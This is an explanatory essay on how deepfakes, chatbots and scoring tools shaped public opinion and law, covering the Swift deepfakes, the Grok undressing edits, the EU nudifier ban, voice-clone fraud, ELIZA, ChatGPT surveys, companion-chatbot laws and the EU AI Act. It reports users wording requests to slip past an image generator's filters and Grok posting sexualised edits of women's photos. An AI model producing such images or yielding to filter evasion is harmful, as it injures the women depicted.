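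Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents. Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician among voters of both parties, and worked better than silence or an apology.

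The denials worked when participants read about the scandal, but had little effect when they watched a video of it. So the dividend was real, but it was smallest for video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes were supposed to discredit. Politicians had already been dismissing written reports as "fake news" without using AI. The experiments predate today's realistic video generators, and voters may have become more willing to doubt what they see. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was made with AI. Many people repeated the claim, though thousands had attended the rally.

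A 2020 experiment in Britain found a related harm. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people either the full Obama video, including Peele's explanation, or a clip without the explanation. The clip fooled few viewers, but it left more people unsure whether it was real than the full video did, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

### Taylor Swift and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

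In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post had about 45 million views before X suspended the account, and the company blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. Users had made the images with an ordinary commercial image generator by wording their requests to avoid its filters. The White House called the episode alarming, and within a week senators from both parties had introduced a bill to let victims sue.

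The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law first, came from the experience of schoolgirls such as Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas whose classmate made fake nudes of her and her friends in 2023. Her mother spent months trying to get the pictures off Snapchat, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. The House passed the Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Publishing an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, whether real or fake, can now be punished by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

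Seven and a half years had passed since the Reddit forum. The 2019 count had been public for more than five years, and nearly every state had acted. Swift's fame helped, but Congress was responding to teenage victims, who had little in common with the original ones. The victims had changed because a generator that needs only one photograph can be used against anyone.

Civil liberties groups objected that the Act has no real penalty for false requests, so platforms will delete lawful material to be safe. Trump had told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than him. Another weakness is the Act's definition of a fake, which covers a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. This makes deception part of the test in a law that is not about deception. The definition also covers only nudity and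 sexual acts.

### Grok and the European ban

Seven months later, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, would edit other people's photographs in public. Someone could reply to a woman's picture with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result underneath. According to one 24-hour analysis in early January 2026, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, compared with about 80 for the five largest deepfake websites combined. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for days or weeks. The company limited the feature to paying users and then announced that it would stop such edits on X, but people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

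Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose drafters had fake nudes in mind, does not cover such images. The pictures directly influenced the wording of a Canadian criminal bill, which legislators amended in April to include "nearly nude" images.

The European Union first responded to deepfakes with a labelling rule. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and legislators passed in 2024, required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Labels suit political deception fairly well, but they do not protect the people depicted in sexual deepfakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about a universal basic income, with or without a note that ChatGPT had written it. The note lowered the article's perceived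 accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the range, but did not make people more worried about misinformation generally.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, meant chiefly to simplify it and postpone some duties. They contained no ban on undressing tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* records that the member states added one to their negotiating position in March 2026, and that Parliament included a similar ban at the same time. The Grok case came in January 2026, between the Commission's proposal and these drafts. It was not the only pressure, since the British government had announced its own plan to ban such tools in December, but successive drafts rarely show the influence of one prominent case so plainly.

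Negotiators agreed on the text in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording, which covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* sets out three ways to break the rule:

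- selling a system whose purpose is to make such content
- selling any system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
- using a system to make it

The second of these applies to general image generators as well as "nudifier" apps. Legislators who had thought only of the apps would probably have left Grok out. Bikini pictures still seem to fall mostly outside the wording, because a bikini covers the intimate parts.

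Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that removing content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough", in effect criticising the Act's original approach.

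Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and their main safeguard was a box in which users confirm that they have consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a picture of a woman who does not exist, to avoid harming a real one. None refused it, and six produced a nude result for free. This does not strictly prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture was not real. A regulator would have the same difficulty, and would need either to see how the sites process pictures or to find volunteers willing to donate their own.

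### Fraud by face and voice

People had thought of deepfakes as something shown to the public, either on a pornography site or in a news feed, but a fraud can work by deceiving one person. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to a Hungarian account after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The insurer said that criminals had cloned the boss's voice, though nobody released a recording to prove it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which the finance director and all the other colleagues were fakes.

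The FBI did not count such losses separately until its report for 2025. That year it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) breaks down part of the total.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses that mentioned AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment schemes, often with faked celebrities or financiers | $632 million |
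| Faked instructions to a business to pay | over $30 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million |
| Faked job interviews | about $13 million |
| "Distress" calls in the cloned voice of a relative | over $5 million |

Older adults bore $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, the American association for people over 50. The distress call, which newspapers describe most often, accounts for well under 1 per cent of the total, so someone who knew only this vivid example from a neglected category would misjudge where the money goes. Voice cloning as a whole must cost more than $5 million, because it also occurs in business fraud and investment schemes, but the FBI sorts losses by type of scheme, not by tool.

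All these figures depend on what victims noticed, so the total is too low because people who never suspected a cloned voice would not report one. Some victims may also mistake a human mimic for AI. Even so, victims linked AI to only 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to online crime that year, so most fraudsters either don't use AI or hide it well.

It's debatable whether lawmakers neglected fraud because they were focused on other uses of deepfakes. Stealing money by impersonation was a crime long before 2017, and a special offence for doing it with AI would add little. The gap is in the rules for companies that sell the tools. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no effective check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. The EU's new ban requires safeguards against sexual images from any image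 generator, but there is no equivalent for cloned voices used in scams, such as calls asking grandparents for bail money. The nearest American rule came in February 2024, when the Federal Communications Commission declared that the existing limits on robocalls apply to AI voices, which leaves out scammers who dial by hand. The commission had been studying AI calls since the previous autumn, but it made the declaration two and a half weeks after the Biden call.

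The two ideas also left out most harmless or useful deepfakes. MIT Technology Review (2020) collected examples that were humorous, mundane or beneficial, and the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used face replacement that year to protect gay men and lesbians who had fled persecution. American laws hardly affected such uses, and the harm to them was mostly to their reputation.

In China, the technology became famous through a different use: Zao, a 2019 app that put users' own faces into film scenes. The usual Chinese word for it, *huanlian*, means "changing faces" and doesn't mention fakery. The complaints were about who owned the face and whether someone could use it to steal money. The anthropologist Gabriele de Seta suggests that this early use is why the Chinese response centred on fraud, image rights and profit. Since January 2023, companies that offer face or voice editing have had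 to prompt users to get the consent of the person whose face or voice is edited. This single provision covers both sexual fakes and cloned voices, which no American law or EU rule yet does. But the Chinese government also regulates online content far more closely than Western governments do, and its rules also require labels and ban false news, so it might have written much the same provision if the first Chinese face-swaps had been pornographic.

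## Chatbots and the public's idea of AI

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Chatbots have existed since the 1960s, but the idea became concrete for most people when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT, whereas people had only watched AlphaGo and deepfakes. A much cruder chatbot had already shown how quickly people form beliefs about a machine that answers them.

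### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s and named it after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966), the paper that introduced the program, explains how it worked. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, some of which outranked others. Each keyword came with templates for cutting a sentence into pieces and rules for assembling the pieces into a reply. One template was (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. Its rule was WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, in which the 3 stands for the third piece, the words between YOU and ME.

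If a user types "Sometimes you frighten me", the template splits this into "sometimes", "you", "frighten" and "me", and ELIZA replies, "What makes you think I frighten you". It would do the same with any other verb. After finding a keyword, ELIZA discards everything after the next comma or full stop, so it might answer "I am tired, because my house burned down" with "How long have you been tired?" If the input contains no keyword, as in "It rained all week", ELIZA returns to something from earlier in the conversation or uses a stock phrase. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* gives "please go on" as an example.

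Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know nothing without surprising the patient. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise supply the understanding that the program lacks. The program worked about as well as the 1966 paper suggested. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, once running again, reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

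Weizenbaum had wanted to show how superficial such conversations were. But many users confided intimate details to ELIZA, and some psychotherapists believed it could automate talk therapy, according to the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* reports that he was also shocked that people thought ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum described a secretary who had watched him work on the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

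Willison (2026) quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That seems too strong a description of his secretary, who knew what ELIZA was and may have wanted privacy for what she was typing. In 1966 Weizenbaum had warned more cautiously that people were starting to make important decisions based on computer output, and that someone had to judge whether to believe it. ELIZA showed how easily a program could seem credible.

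Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines, not as a chatbot, and that the therapist was only a sample script. Then a programmer at a nearby company wrote a copy of the therapist that spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and in 1977 a magazine printed another for home computers. Weizenbaum had feared "that the example will run away with what it is supposed to illustrate", and Shrager thinks this is what happened. Shrager relies on the 1966 paper and a draft outline of planned experiments, but Weizenbaum later told a historian that he meant the program as a simulation or caricature of a therapist. He could have had both purposes.

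ELIZA was famous among computer scientists and hobbyists, but most people never used it, and no law came of it.

### ChatGPT and the meaning of "AI"

OpenAI had offered programmers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020. ChatGPT let anyone use a newer version for free through a text box. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT's release as a staged event that let people judge AI from experience, when public debate had mostly been abstract.

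Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, extracted 93,623 requests from screenshots of ChatGPT posted on Twitter. The largest groups concerned Covid vaccines, rap lyrics, translation, role-playing games and rhyming poems, each less than 1 per cent of the total. Because people post what amuses them, the requests are a fair sample of what their followers saw but not of how they used ChatGPT.

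Miyazaki and colleagues also compared the words most typical of posts tagged as about AI before and after the release. Before it, these included "data", "machine" and "bigdata", terms used by professional data analysts. Afterwards they included "openai" and "gpt", along with "memecoins" and "binance", because people promoting cryptocurrencies had started using the tag. The number of people posting about AI rose steeply, but there was no lasting change in how favourable the posts were.

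The posts about ChatGPT itself did become more critical. Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied 3.8 million of them, from 1.6 million users in 117 countries over the first two months, and found that few early users had changed their minds. Programmers and others with technical skills had joined the discussion early and liked ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living tended to join later and were more sceptical. A made-up example shows how this works. If 80 of the first 100 users are favourable, and 150 of the next 300 are, the favourable share falls from 80 per cent to

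$$\frac{80+150}{400} = 57.5\%,$$

although nobody has revised an opinion. News reports that the public is "turning against" a technology may therefore describe a change in who is talking about it.

Surveys can avoid this problem by recruiting a similar cross-section of people each time. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues did this for *From tools to thieves* (2025), the metaphor study that Making Science Public summarises, recruiting about 1,000 Americans in most months from May 2023 to August 2024. They asked participants to complete the sentence "AI is like" and got 11,790 usable answers. About 10 per cent compared AI to a tool such as a calculator, 10 per cent to a brain, 9 per cent to a search engine and 8 per cent to an assistant. Only 0.5 per cent called it a thief. Six months or more after ChatGPT's release, there was no single idea of AI that most people shared.

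To find out whether the answers were becoming more human, the researchers used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in each sentence:

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}.$$

Comparing AI to a teacher gives a score above zero and counts as human-like, because "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". The proportion of human-like answers rose by 34 per cent over the period. A similar measure of warmth rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. Comparisons with a friend, a teacher or an assistant became more common, and comparisons with a computer or a search engine became less common. The method is crude, because a comparison with a person may not describe a human quality. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", a reason that could also describe an encyclopedia.

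These changes are consistent with people coming to see AI less as a data processor and more as a conversation partner. They took more than a year, so people's ideas about AI kept changing after their first impression of ChatGPT. But Cheng and colleagues began after ChatGPT had become famous, so their data cannot show what people would have written in 2021.

### Swiss opinion in 2022 and 2023

A Swiss study does have a baseline. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 others in July and August 2023. Both groups read the same explanation of AI, which described software that learns from data and gave examples such as Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition. They were also told to disregard film robots such as HAL 9000.

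They then considered seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's treatment and releasing a prisoner. For each, they said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and how much control a human should keep. The figures below are averages over all seven.

| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
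|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| *Separate question:* only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The two unfavourable answers together rose about five points, from 47.3 to 52.1 per cent. "Not acceptable at all" alone rose six points, so part of the change was a shift from mild to strong objection. Most people still wanted humans and AI to share the work, though that majority shrank from 72 to 67 per cent. Answers also varied widely around the average, depending on the use. In 2023 only about 3 per cent would let AI stop a patient's treatment without human oversight, while around 40 per cent found it entirely acceptable for AI to detect fake news.

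None of the seven decisions involves a chatbot. If ChatGPT caused the change, people applied their judgement of one kind of AI to quite different kinds, as participants did in Longoni and colleagues' experiments on government algorithms. Alternatively, questions about AI may have seemed hypothetical in 2022, and people may have answered more seriously once they believed that such systems might soon exist.

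It's also possible that ChatGPT had little to do with it. A comparison of two dates measures

$$\text{observed change} = \text{effect of ChatGPT} + \text{change that would have happened anyway},$$

and gives no way to separate the two terms. Acceptance may already have been falling before 2022, and two surveys can't reveal a trend that began before the first of them. Anything else that happened in the intervening 17 months, from other AI products to a general loss of trust in companies or hospitals, could also have contributed. Nor was there a comparison group to be found, since by the summer of 2023 96 per cent of the Swiss sample had heard of ChatGPT and 45 per cent had tried it. Baumann and colleagues accordingly say that the boom in AI products was "associated with" the fall, and that they can't identify the mechanism.

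American polls make a slow, earlier trend less likely. The Pew Research Center regularly asks people whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was still 50 per cent in 2025. This timing suggests that something in the first half of 2023 caused the rise. It could have been ChatGPT, the newspaper stories about its mistakes, or the open letter of March 2023 in which well-known researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Much of this would not have happened without ChatGPT, so it's debatable whether the stories and the letter count as rival causes.

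University-educated Swiss respondents kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

### Sentience before and after LaMDA

In June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings, and needed legal protection. Google fired him. The public couldn't try LaMDA, so most people knew it only through this story.

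Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues happened to have surveyed 1,232 Americans on such questions seven months earlier, and they asked 1,169 others the same questions in April and May 2023 (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025). People had become more inclined to see minds in AI systems, more concerned about how humans treat AI, and more afraid of it. By 2023, one in five believed that some existing AI system was sentient. In another survey that year, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

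But much of this predated Lemoine. In 2021, 37 per cent of respondents already supported legal rights for sentient robots and AIs, compared with 38 per cent in 2023. People can favour rights for sentient robots without believing any exist, and filmmakers had been raising the question for decades. LaMDA and ChatGPT probably made an old idea seem more urgent. The data can't show how much each contributed, because both came between the two surveys.

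Journalists' choice of words is a less likely cause, given how little human-like wording mattered in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

### The New York schools ban

ChatGPT's largest effect on legislation was in Brussels, where it disrupted the drafting of the EU's AI Act, but school systems reacted much sooner. In early January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked it on the department's devices and networks. Newspapers presented the decision as a response to cheating, since ChatGPT could write a passable essay in seconds. A department spokeswoman gave broader reasons, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the answers, and said that quick answers do not build critical thinking.

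The block affected teachers planning lessons as well as pupils faking essays, although schools could apply for an exemption. It also did little to stop cheating, because pupils could use ChatGPT at home or on their phones. On 18 May the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced that the department would lift the block. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had obscured what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, and promised schools training and examples of good use.

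The decision fits the first half of the claim about prominent uses quite well, because officials thought of the chatbot as a machine for writing homework and made a rule to suit that use. But the rule lasted four and a half months, whereas Europe's definition of a genetically modified organism has lasted for decades.

The department could cancel its block without a vote, a court case or a treaty. No company had built a business on the block and no inspectors enforced it, so nobody lost anything when it ended. Officials saw the technology in use every day, and teachers could tell them what the block prevented. The block almost exactly fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, though the department hadn't planned it that way.

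The fear of a surge in cheating may have been exaggerated. Stanford University researchers who had surveyed American high schools for years found that about as many pupils admitted to cheating in 2023 as before ChatGPT. Those surveys covered only the first months after its release, and pupils have had more practice using chatbots since.

### Agents and the limits of the chatbot idea

Someone who learned about AI from ChatGPT in 2023 probably pictures a system that answers one question at a time and sometimes invents facts. By late 2026, AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent typically runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model. This cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, before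 a person checks the work.

The chatbot idea partly survives this change. People still give agents instructions in plain language, often in the same window where they chat. But chatting is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that a job takes 200 steps, and that a single error ruins it. The chance of success is

$$p^{200},$$

which is 13 per cent when *p* is 0.99 and 82 per cent when it is 0.999. A person chatting with the two models would hardly notice the difference, since one gives a wrong answer every hundred questions and the other every thousand. The same difference separates an agent that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. (Real agents check and repair some of their work, so the sums are only illustrative.)

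Thinking of AI as a chatbot also misleads people about what can go wrong. People read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, and the usual risks are that they believe something false or become too attached to the chatbot. An AI agent, however, can delete files or send messages before its user has read anything.

Experiments suggest that the two kinds of AI also provoke different reactions. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient did more to make people see a mind in it and care how others treat it, while describing it as autonomous did more to make them feel threatened. Neither description had a consistent effect on which policies participants supported. If people come to think of AI as something that works alone,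 they may worry more about its power and less about its feelings. But the participants only read short descriptions, and people who use an agent every day might react quite differently.

Public opinion on AI rules doesn't seem to depend much on chatbots either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A regulation that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first, and the preference was about equally strong in all three areas. Everyone read a short account of the benefits and risks in each area before choosing, so the survey measures what people think after being told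 about uses other than chatbots, not what first comes to mind.

Like most polls on AI, it measured support, trust and fear. To learn whether the public's idea of AI has kept up, pollsters would need to ask more concrete questions, such as how long a task people think AI can complete without help, and compare the answers with what agents can do. How people use AI is an indirect clue. In an AP-NORC poll of Americans in July 2025, 60 per cent had used it to look up information and 37 per cent had used it for work tasks. If most people still use AI mainly to ask questions, their idea of it probably hasn't changed much since 2023.

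### Laws on companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort, are the clearest example of legislation designed around conversational AI. The case that drew the most attention was that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later supported a bill in California.

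New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. New York also requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and then at least every three hours. California requires this notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled. For users the company knows to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break.

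The laws explicitly cover AI as a conversation partner. California defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or technical help, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. A coding agent would normally fall outside the law, and there is no reason to include it. The harm that prompted these laws happens through conversation, so the prominence of chatbots did not obviously distort them.

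New York's definition is narrower and may miss general-purpose chatbots, which people also confide in. To be covered, a system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a personal dialogue, which describes an app designed as a companion. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to rely on it as a confidant. Whether New York's rules apply to such a product may depend on whether it asks about feelings without a prompt. California's definition is based on what a system is capable of, so it covers general chatbots more easily.

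The reminders are harder to defend. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least once a week, through diaries, interviews and transcripts of their chats. It concluded that the systems' personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine. A reminder might help with that, but many of the participants had quite subtle ideas of what the AI was, and valued it because it was always available and felt less risky to confide in than a person. Telling them that it isn't human would give them no new information. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew that she was talking to a program when she asked him to leave the room.

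Companion chatbots may also gain the abilities of agents, such as reading a user's email, booking appointments or spending money. They could then do harm without saying anything upsetting. The New York and California laws regulate what a companion says and shows to its user, but leave its actions on the user's behalf to general laws on privacy, fraud and contracts.

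## The EU AI Act: a law drafted for single-purpose systems

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The drafters had pictured software that does one job, usually making or supporting a decision about a person. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still amending the proposal when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act later became the first comprehensive AI law in any large economy.

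### The systems on the list

The proposal regulated uses of AI according to their risk. The European Parliament's summary of it, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), gives examples. The Commission wanted to ban "social scoring" of citizens by governments, and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. Exam-scoring software and robot-assisted surgery counted as high-risk. The vast majority of AI systems, including spam filters and video games, faced no new duties.

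The annexes to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* listed high-risk uses under eight headings. These included software that filters job applications, sets credit scores, decides who receives public benefits, estimates whether someone will reoffend, or looks for signs of lying at a border. Separate rules for face recognition barred police from scanning crowds in real time except to find missing children and other victims, stop an imminent threat or catch suspects in serious crimes, and normally required a judge or independent authority to approve each use first.

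Nearly all of these systems take information about a person and return a score, a match or a yes-or-no answer. The Commission's main worry about hiring and credit tools was that they would repeat past discrimination.

When the Commission proposed the Act, OpenAI had already been offering GPT-3, a general model, to programmers for ten months. The proposal defined AI broadly enough to include software that generates "content", and it required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot. But the experts in Brussels were not worried about general models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Byte by byte* that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked the Commission's expert group to consider red lines for AI that people can no longer understand or control, but his colleagues did not take him seriously. Their idea of AI was a policy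 image shared among specialists, and it probably had little in common with what the public had learned from AlphaGo or from films.

### COMPAS

The best-known scoring tool is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation by Julia Angwin and three colleagues. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

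| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Of those who did *not* reoffend, share the tool had rated higher-risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who *did* reoffend, share the tool had rated lower-risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those the tool rated higher-risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. A black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to have received a high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by pointing to the last row. A high score meant nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race, so a judge could read it the same way for everyone.

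Both were right about the figures. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the rates are tied together. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* the share of its high scorers who do, and *FNR* the share of its reoffenders that the tool missed, then the share of harmless people it wrongly flags is

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR).$$

For black defendants this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 ≈ 0.23. When *p* differs between two groups, a tool that makes mistakes cannot give them equal values of all three other rates. (Here *p* also measures who gets arrested, which depends partly on where the police look.)

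Most people who heard about COMPAS learned only that the algorithm was biased. The proposal's list of high-risk systems includes tools that assess the risk of "offending or reoffending", which is what COMPAS does. But COMPAS may have influenced the list only indirectly. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission illustrated algorithmic bias with a study of young offenders in Catalonia, and cited research showing that face-analysis programs made more errors on darker-skinned women.

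The proposal required training data to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. Perfect records would not have settled the argument over COMPAS, because the formula produces unequal error rates whenever the groups actually reoffend at different rates. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and the proposal left that open.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

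In Europe, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for childcare allowance and sent the riskiest ones to staff for checking. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Over more than a decade, officials wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded that they repay whole years of allowance. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice", and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

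The Commission published its proposal three months later. Its list of high-risk uses covered systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. The wording fits the scandal closely, but the Parliament had already put social security on its own list of high-risk sectors in October 2020.

AI also played a smaller part in the scandal than later accounts suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that biased algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia falsely accused thousands of people. In the Netherlands, the model chose which files to check, but people decided how much to demand, under a law that the courts long read as requiring full repayment. A separate fraud team investigated many of the parents based on its own suspicions about childcare agencies. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, mostly spread a person's annual income evenly over the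 year and treated any mismatch as a debt, a calculation that a spreadsheet could do. In November 2021 the Council narrowed the definition of AI to exclude traditional software, which would probably have excluded Robodebt.

### How researchers and officials define AI

Before the proposal, some researchers worried that lawmakers would regulate AI as science fiction depicts it. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups. They sorted definitions of AI into those that compared machines with people and those that described how well a system reasons or pursues a goal.

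Researchers preferred to define AI in terms of goals or correct reasoning. Of 18 who wrote their own definition, 72 per cent did so, and in a separate survey of 86 researchers, 65 per cent chose an example of that sort. By contrast, 57 per cent of the definitions in the policy documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

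The difference matters because defining AI by its likeness to humans can leave out systems already in use. In earlier research, city employees had not counted number-plate readers as AI, but 80 per cent of the researchers in the first survey did. Krafft and colleagues warned that policy might focus on hypothetical machines and overlook the ones the police already had. The sample of written definitions is tiny, and company and charity reports aren't laws, but the warning was reasonable.

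The Commission avoided this mistake. Krafft and colleagues had recommended a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The Commission's proposal used almost the same words but added "content" to the list of outputs. Its list of high-risk uses described tools that existed in 2021 and had already harmed people. The drafters had followed good advice for their time, but the list began to look incomplete within two years.

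### Poems and job applicants

The proposal sorted systems by "intended purpose", the use that the provider (the company supplying the system) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider whose system had a purpose on the high-risk list needed good data, records, human oversight and accuracy tests. The provider also had to assess the system against these requirements, put a CE mark on it and enter it in a public database.

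This approach came from European product safety law, which the proposal extended to AI in toys, lifts and medical devices. A lift has one purpose, so an inspector knows what to test. COMPAS and the Dutch model helped fill the list, but the practice of asking what a product is for is much older than either, and drafters might well have organised the law the same way without them.

Suppose a company offers a language model that writes whatever people request. One customer asks for a birthday poem, which raises no concern under the proposal. Another, a recruiter with 300 applications and ten interview slots, pastes in the CVs and asks for a ranking. The list covers systems for "screening or filtering applications". The model is the same in both cases, but 290 applicants may miss out on an interview because of its ranking.

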